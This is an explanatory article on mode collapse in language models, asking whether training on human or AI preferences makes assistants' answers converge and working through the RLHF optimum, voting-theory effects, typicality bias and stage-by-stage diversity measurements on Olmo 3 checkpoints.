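# Does training on human feedback make AI answers converge, and does asking for variety help?

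## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Mode collapse is when a language model mostly gives one or a few of the many good answers to a prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Verbalized Sampling* by sending the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times. All five replies were the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Near-repeats are more common than exact ones. In another example, three requests for a story about a bear each produced an old bear ambling through the forest or the morning mist, with small differences in season and fur.

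The pattern also appears in large samples. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four recent models five plain requests, such as "Write a story", and collected 1,000 stories per request from each model, for a total of 20,000. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

AI answers are often said to converge because of how developers turn language models into assistants. On this account, people give higher ratings to safe and familiar answers, and training on those ratings pushes the model toward such answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, calls a severe loss of diversity a side effect of learning from preferences. It adds that the loss persists because the typical single reply gets better and nobody can see the narrowing without comparing many replies. A common remedy is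 to ask the model for variety. Both ideas are too vague to test as they stand, and breaking them into testable claims takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and how developers train it.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding or sampling, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a complete answer gives the probability of that answer, so a model and a prompt define a probability distribution over answers. A user sees only one draw from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the same distinction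 between the network, which supplies the probabilities, and decoding, which supplies the randomness. If five draws are identical, the likely reason is that one answer has nearly all the probability.

Small differences in the probability of each token compound quickly. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of twenty steps, the model produces the most likely twenty-token reply about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it produces that reply about 82% of the time.

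Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the model draws each token. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 2 flattens them to about 52%, 28% and 20%, and 0.5 sharpens them to about 91%, 7% and 2%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the top token. The adjustment doesn't depend on quality, so a higher temperature makes both fresh ideas and nonsense more likely. Many experiments therefore combine it with a cut-off called top-p, which at 0.9 restricts the draw to the smallest group of tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability.

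### How developers make an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one example, the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models.

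Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples need not come from people. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, developers used about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

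The next stage of training uses preference data, in which a human or AI judge has chosen between two or more answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these preferences so that it can score any answer. They then train the assistant to make its own high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

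Many recent pipelines end with verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, instead of anyone's preference. The main Olmo 3 assistants went through SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in that order, while a variant called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to verifiable rewards. Commercial developers describe the same outline in less detail. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for instance, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained and then substantially post-trained to make it an effective assistant.

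Preference feedback is thus one of several influences on a finished chatbot. The early history of the idea shows how easily people can blame one influence for the effects of the others.

### Where the idea came from

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus (2022) made the phenomenon widely known among people who study language models. The name comes from a similar, well-known failure in generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model. Janus compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with the base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question, often with a probability above 99% on individual tokens. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002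 strongly favored 97.

Raising the temperature did not undo this. The bug answers hardly changed at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of a reply and had the model continue from there. The new text usually fit the change at first, then gradually returned to nearly the same ending.

The post's title originally mentioned RLHF. Janus later heard from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, so Janus removed the term from the title and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had said that its deployed instruction-following models were trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. The case is therefore still relevant to human feedback in a broad sense, but it cannot show that RLHF in particular caused the collapse. Janus had found the RLHF explanation attractive partly because it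 made theoretical sense, since predicting text well requires a model to spread its probability as widely as real text does, and reinforcement learning has no such requirement. By Janus's account, dozens of people heard the claim over several months without correcting it.

### Four claims in one

The usual explanation contains four statements, and any of them could be true while the next is false:

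1. Variety falls. The same prompt draws a narrower range of answers from the assistant than from its base model.
2. Training on preferences causes the fall, as opposed to the imitation of example answers, the automatic checks, or the particular data used at each stage.
3. The answers that remain are the safe and average ones.
4. The same thing happens to any system trained on feedback.

A fall in variety is the easiest of these to check. Researchers can give a model the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, before and after post-training and count the different answers. This does not show whether the model is less varied than people, since a base model need not match human variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small instruction-trained models' solutions to programming problems with human solutions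 and found some models too repetitive and some too varied.

Testing the causal statement also requires copies of a model saved between training stages, and ideally sister models that skipped a stage or saw different data. Researchers disagree about how well the causes are understood. Karouzos and colleagues describe the algorithmic causes as well understood, yet the earlier studies they list variously attribute convergence to DPO, the reward step and SFT. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which tested 23 models in 13 languages, describes the causes as unclear. It seems fair to treat the question as open until experiments separate the effects of each stage.

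Testing whether the answers that remain after training are safe and average requires examining their content, not just counting how many different answers there are. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour the "safest" stories, but they offer this as speculation and leave it for later work. A test would also have to rule out the possibility that post-training mainly removes wrong or incoherent answers, which would reduce variety without losing anything of value to the user. A single well-measured exception would refute the universal statement.

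The practical claim, that asking restores variety, is separate from all four, because asking could work or fail whatever caused the collapse. In an early success, Janus used a prompt that imitated a Python programming session to make text-davinci-002's "random" numbers much more evenly distributed. A fair test compares the new wording with a direct request for one answer, repeated in separate conversations. It collects the same number of answers from both and checks whether quality has suffered. Testers should also define "restores", because the new wording may produce more variety than a direct request but still much less than the base model had.

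### The most common answer is not the average one

Descriptions of mode collapse often use "most common", "typical" and "average" interchangeably. Suppose ten people say how many books they pack for a holiday, and the answers are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The mode, or most common answer, is 1, although six of the ten people gave a different answer. The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 2. The mean, or average, is 3. A model that always replies "1" has collapsed onto the mode, one that always replies "3" has collapsed onto the mean, and one that always replies "8" has collapsed onto an unusual answer. None of these models has any variety in its answers.

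Jokes and stories have no mean or median, so calling a story "average" can only mean it is ordinary by some standard, such as its probability under the base model or its resemblance to what people write. Real cases do not always fit this description. The number 97 is far from the middle of the range from 0 to 100, and it was not davinci's most common answer either. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno generated as in a collection of contemporary English novels. A gentle story about a lighthouse keeper may well be safe, but it is hardly typical of published fiction.

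### Variety of what, and how to measure it

AI answers can lack variety at three levels. A model can repeat itself on a single prompt, as with the coffee joke. It can also give the same kind of answer to different prompts. Janus got almost the same template from "Are AIs real?" as from "Are bugs real?", and relayed an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that was trained too heavily to score well on positive sentiment and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. Finally, models from different companies give similar answers.

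Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish repetition within a model from similarity between models. One can occur without the other. If ten models each repeat a single joke, but a different one each, there is no variety within any model, though the group offers ten jokes. If all ten draw evenly on the same ten jokes, every user gets some variety, but switching models adds none. The two may be moving in opposite directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of text. Most of the significant changes were toward greater similarity among each model's own answers and less similarity between models. Figures pooled across models can hide this distinction. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*,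 asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 replies. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the models also share the same rarer metaphors.

Most studies measure semantic diversity, or how much answers differ in meaning, by embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers sample many answers to one prompt, compute the distance between the embeddings of every pair, and average the results. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model for each prompt, which gives 1,225 pairs. The method takes little computation and gives paraphrases similar embeddings, but it is coarse, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and so lie fairly close together even when their ideas differ. When Qiu and colleagues had people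 rate 90 pairs of answers for shared meaning, the ratings correlated at 0.417 with embedding similarity and at 0.606 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

The distinct count is closer to what a user cares about, because it is the number of answers in a sample that a reader would find usefully different from one another. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) draws ten answers at temperature 1 and treats two as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count once. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs to make this judgement. It agreed with human labels on 79% of a further 100 pairs, so small differences in distinct counts deserve little weight.

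Collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt match. "Match" may mean identical wording or, more usefully for long texts, the same underlying idea. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) gives a way to estimate this probability from a sample, which is to divide the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. Dividing 1 by the result gives the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would produce the same match rate.

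Suppose two models each tell ten coffee jokes, and each sample contains four different jokes. Ten answers make 45 pairs. In model A's sample, one joke appears seven times, which gives 21 matching pairs. In model B's sample, two jokes appear four times each, which gives six matching pairs per joke, or 12 in all.

| | How often each joke appears | Distinct count | Matching pairs | Collision probability | Effective number |
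|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 21 of 45 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Model B | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 12 of 45 | 0.27 | 3.8 |

The two models have the same distinct count, but someone who asks model A twice will hear the same joke almost half the time. Collision probability, the chance that two answers match, also misses some differences. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) compares a source that splits evenly between two answers with one that gives two thirds of its probability to one answer and a sixth to each of two others. Both have a collision probability of exactly one half, although the second source has three possible answers and the first has only two.

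None of these numbers measures how much variety there should be. Answers to a request for the capital of France, for example, should collide every time. Skobelev and colleagues therefore divide the model's collision probability by that of a reference group, such as people who answered the same survey question. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers match each other as often as the people's do, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people.

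## Why would training on preferences favour a few typical answers?

Researchers give two main reasons to expect training on preferences to narrow a model's answers. First, the training objective can make the model almost always give an answer that raters only slightly prefer. Second, raters may prefer familiar text to unfamiliar text of the same quality. Both arguments use the same formula.

### The training objective

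In RLHF, developers look for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is a prompt and y is an answer. The model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E[...] is the average over answers that the model produces. The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), so it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

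The KL penalty discourages a model from collapsing onto one answer but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the reference model tells a particular joke one time in ten. A new model that always tells that joke has a KL of ln 10, or about 2.3, so its penalty is 2.3β. At β = 1, the joke must score at least 2.3 points above the reference model's average for the collapse to count as an improvement. At β = 0.1, it needs only 0.23 points.

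The best possible model under this objective has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The star marks the optimum, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales. This distribution is the optimum because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution, and that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. DPO aims at the same optimum, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, so what follows applies to both methods.

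Comparing two answers makes the formula easier to use, because Z(x) cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base most of their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. It includes the exponential of the reward gap divided by β, and a small β makes that exponent large.

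### How a slight majority grows

Reward models usually learn from preference data through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The reward gap, r₁ − r₂, is then the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer answer 1. If 55% of raters prefer answer 1, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The table gives the optimum for two answers that were equally likely before training.

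| β | Odds in favour of the preferred answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 520 million to 1 | almost 100% |

The raters are equally divided in every row. Only the price of moving away from the reference model differs.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who uses 0.001 with rewards that barely differ may see much less narrowing than this figure suggests.

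Close splits among raters are common too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects with trained labellers. In their example with no penalty, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. If the reward model learns this split perfectly, the model that maximises reward gives the first answer every time.

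With a penalty, the optimum also depends on how often the reference model gives each answer. One of their example prompts is a request to suggest a drink. Suppose raters prefer coffee to tea by 55 to 45, but the reference model suggests tea four times as often as coffee. The optimum then suggests coffee 23% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05. The two drinks are equally likely only at β ≈ 0.145. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a weak one moves it towards the raters' majority choice, and the model offers a balanced mix only in a band between them.

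Xiao and colleagues regard the mismatch between the raters' split and the model's split as a bias in the algorithm, and they call the extreme case preference collapse. By their analysis, the two splits agree only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no real language model does. They generated random pairs of answers with two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so one answer can get a much higher probability than the other simply because it is shorter.

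It is less obvious that a model should match the raters' split. If 55% of users want coffee and 45% want tea, an assistant that always suggests coffee satisfies 55% of them, while one that suggests the drinks in those same proportions satisfies about 50.5%. Always picking the majority answer is therefore the better policy for a single reply to an unknown user. Only someone who asks repeatedly, or who looks at what many users receive, would notice the loss of variety. Raters compare individual answers, so neither their judgements nor the objective rewards variety across replies. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore treat collapse as the result of training that solves the stated problem correctly, rather than as a malfunction.

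### One score for many raters

When raters split 55 to 45 between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or 55% may strongly want one and 45% the other. Standard preference data looks the same in both cases, because developers pool the comparisons and train a single reward model on them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to assign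 any score.

Borda count measures how many raters prefer an answer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Including it helps by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of users would prefer an answer without it. At β = 0.1, if the model starts out equally likely to include or omit the information, the optimum is about a million times as likely to omit it as to include it.

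Borda count can also select a compromise that is nobody's favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the rule can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 100 raters rank four stories. Fifty-one rank the dark story first and the comic one last, and the other 49 do the reverse. Everyone ranks the gentle story second and a duller version of it third. The gentle story wins under Borda count, even though 51 raters prefer the dark story to each of the others.

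| Story | Raters who rank it first | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 | 67% |
| Dark | 51 | 51% |
| Comic | 49 | 49% |
| Gentle but duller | 0 | 33% |

The dark story beats each of the others by 51 to 49, but the gentle story has the highest Borda count. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these votes puts the gentle story about 0.5 points above the dark one, which at β = 0.1 becomes odds of roughly 140 to 1. This is one way that training could arrive at inoffensive answers even if no rater especially likes them. But without the duller version in the comparison, the dark story wins narrowly, so what a reward model learns from divided raters depends partly on which other answers are in the data.

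Pooling does not always distort the ranking of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the disagreement is random noise that affects every answer alike, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit. They also prove that no method can guarantee this ranking in general from comparisons alone. Voting theory has limits when applied to language models, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model can write an enormous number of answers and changes as developers collect new data.

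### Why a possible answer may never appear

Some researchers treat the KL penalty as a protection against collapse. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a model's distribution, and they interpret training with the penalty as updating the original model instead. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) add a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, partly to avoid mode collapse. The formula supports this view up to a point, because an exponential is never zero. As long as rewards are finite, every answer that was possible under the reference model is still possible at the optimum.

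This is compatible with the claim that the objective is "designed to" collapse, because the two sides define collapse differently. One side says a model has collapsed when other answers have become impossible. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model keeps its variety only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. The stricter standard is the relevant one for users. In the 55 to 45 example with β = 0.05, the less popular answer keeps a probability of about 2%, so someone who draws ten replies has an 84% chance of getting the same answer every time. At β = 0.01, the less popular answer would appear on average once in about 520 million replies.

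A common textbook explanation for the narrowing is the type of KL penalty. The objective uses reverse KL, which counts a deviation only where the new model places probability. Lambert describes it as encouraging a model to concentrate on one likely region and ignore the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A large language model can represent many peaks. They argue that the narrowing occurs because the target itself usually has only one peak, and that reversing the direction of the penalty gives a different target that is often just as narrow.

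All of this describes the end point of perfect training, but real training may stop early or end up elsewhere. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) examine the training process in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so a good answer that it already gives often receives more reinforcement than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose that two good answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, that both earn a reward of 1, and that everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so each good answer is 0.5 above average. Multiplying by the probabilities gives update signals of 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer pulls ahead, and its lead grows as it becomes more common. This effect depends on the presence of worse answers, because if every answer earned the same reward, none would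 be above average.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the path training takes matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the two numbers in the same proportion as the starting model, whatever the value of β. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but some settled on 2. The optimum would have kept both numbers, with 1 more common, so the result looks more like the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe. They think the KL penalty opposes this loop but needs careful tuning to hold it back.

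### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Training would exaggerate whatever tastes the raters had. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts.

Several findings from psychology could explain a bias towards typical answers. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Research on processing fluency suggests that material seems truer and better when it is easy to read. The availability heuristic makes easily recalled things seem more likely, and according to schema congruity theory, people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings are about human judgement in general, so they make the bias plausible but don't establish that it occurs when people rate chatbot answers.

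To express the idea mathematically, Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical the text is, since a base model gives conventional phrasing a higher probability. They then split the reward into two parts, plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The first part is the true quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum multiplies π_ref by itself raised to the power α/β, which gives

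π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which raises the share of typical answers, which were already common, and lowers the share of rare ones. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

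Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 to five equally good jokes. The last column of the table gives the effective number of jokes.

| γ | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Joke 5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 24% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 2.3 |
| 6.7 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1 |

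Nobody in this example thinks that joke 1 is funnier than the others. Its lead in the training text is enough.

### How good is the evidence for the bias?

The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was to two large base models. They then estimated α from how well the difference in predictability forecast which answer was rated more helpful. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative predictability multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, α was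 slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

They also checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more predictable simply by being right. One of the four also uses GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

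In the HelpSteer result, part of α may reflect real quality that the correctness rating missed. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and clear writing is probably easier to predict. The test does show that people's helpfulness ratings favour predictable text beyond what correctness explains, which is enough for training to favour it too. It doesn't show whether that preference is a bias or good judgement.

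The tiebreaker idea also requires raters to choose between answers of similar quality instead of calling them equal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of a successor dataset, provides some evidence that they do. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Something other than that score decided these choices, but it is unclear from this figure whether it was familiarity.

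Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, found that the judges tended to favour answers from models in their own family. Those answers were also more predictable to the judges, with an average probability per token about twice as high as for answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The study does not establish whether predictability caused the preference, but the pattern resembles the one in human ratings.

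### Why the fitted α cannot simply be plugged in

The α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated their α of 0.57 on HelpSteer from the average log-probability per token. We therefore can't combine their estimate with β = 0.1 to conclude that γ is 6.7, the value in the last row of the joke table.

For answers of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, and the most common joke rises from 40% to 41%. For γ to reach 6.7, β would have to be 0.001. Some developers use values in that range, so strong sharpening is still possible, but we can't infer it from the fitted number. No single conversion works for answers of different lengths.

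The estimate also depends on the rating scale. HelpSteer's raters scored answers one at a time, and the analysis recorded only which score was higher. A finer scale, or a direct comparison of the two answers, could give a different α for the same raters. Developers may also rescale a reward model's scores before training, which changes the effective β.

The derivation also uses π_ref for both the base model that measures typicality and the reference model in the KL penalty. In practice, the reference model has usually already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The optimum then multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, and the most typical answer may differ between the two. The bias would still favour the base model's common answers, but the exponent γ no longer describes the result.

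### When training would not narrow the answers

With equal rewards and α = 0, the formula leaves the starting distribution unchanged. If the good answers to a prompt earn equal rewards and the bad ones earn less, the optimum removes the bad answers and keeps the good ones in their original proportions, so the loss of variety is harmless. A negative α, which would mean that raters prefer unusual text, can increase variety. At γ = 0.5, for instance, the most common of the five jokes drops from 40% to 29%.

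The case for convergence therefore depends on several conditions. Rewards must differ between answers that users would consider equally good, whether because of a slight majority, the way votes are pooled, or a preference for familiar answers. These differences must be large relative to β, and training must run long enough for them to affect the model. The first condition isn't always necessary, because the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe can narrow a model's choice among equally rewarded answers as long as worse answers remain. Developers can also change the objective to preserve variety.

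The theory also sometimes predicts the wrong answer. If typicality bias only made the base model's likely answers more likely, the assistant and the base model would have the same most likely answer. But in Janus's random-number test, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was 97, which was not the most likely answer for the base model, davinci. Something else in text-davinci-002's training, perhaps the example answers or the preferences of particular raters, must have made 97 the most likely.

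A narrow optimum may also have little effect on a short training run. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Both changes in that average were well within the margin of error.

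## Which stage of training removes the variety?

The theory of convergence is about preference training, but assistants also go through other stages. When developers save copies of a model between stages, called checkpoints, researchers can measure how much variety each stage removes. They have usually found that variety falls when a model learns to imitate example answers and again when it trains on preferences. Imitation often removes more. Preference training is one of several causes, and its share of the loss depends on the data and the task.

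### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. One is the base model. Three come from Think, the reasoning version, and were taken after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Three come from the same stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The remaining six are RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and measured the semantic diversity of the final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

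| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The assistants' answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On the story task, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how many different phrases it used rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The true loss of semantic diversity may be larger than the table shows, because all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so it probably gave less varied answers than it normally would.

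The figure of −38 for Instruct is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. Think's SFT had already reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's, and training on Instruct's examples raised it to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34%.

The two rounds used different examples. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples for Think. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and contained no reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range probably explains the recovery. They also note that retraining a collapsed model might itself have effects. A version of Instruct that started from the base model would help separate these explanations, but the Olmo 3 family doesn't include one.

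DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Think's answers were already so similar after SFT that the preferred and rejected answers were probably both close to what the model would have said anyway, which left DPO little to change. Think's smaller loss therefore doesn't show that its preference data was harmless. If developers had run DPO before SFT, each stage's share of the lost variety might have been quite different.

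The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows, for four tasks, the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage of Instruct's training.

| Task | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Questions about contested values | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Very short news summaries | 63% | 18% | 18% |
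| Grade-school maths | 61% | 82% | 45% |

For stories and contested questions, most of the loss of variety came before DPO began. For the news summaries, DPO removed the most. In maths, DPO increased variety and the verifiable rewards then removed 37% of the base model's diversity, although part of the loss was wrong answers disappearing. Training with an automatic check can therefore reduce variety even though the check doesn't use human preferences.

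### How much of this comes from human preferences?

Little of Olmo 3's preference data came from people comparing answers. Think trained on about 200,000 pairs from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and marks the stronger model's answer as preferred. Instruct trained on about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model. Variety still fell during DPO. Human raters' liking for familiar text can't have been the direct cause, but it may have had an indirect effect if the models that wrote or judged the answers had learned from human ratings.

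The RL-Zero models seem to be a clean test of feedback without preferences. Five of the six learned from checks on maths, code or instruction-following, and the sixth, General, trained on a broader range. The instruction-following model kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and one of the two code models kept 88%, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove much variety.

But RL-Zero's training changed the base model much less in other ways. On grade-school maths, the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have kept its varied stories largely because nothing in its training taught it to write stories differently. We can't tell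 from this whether verifiable rewards could produce an equally good assistant without losing variety.

RL-Zero has exceptions too. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, three of the six models kept only 49% to 56% of the base model's diversity. One of the three was trained on code, but a later code model that was trained for more steps kept 98%, so longer training alone doesn't explain the loss.

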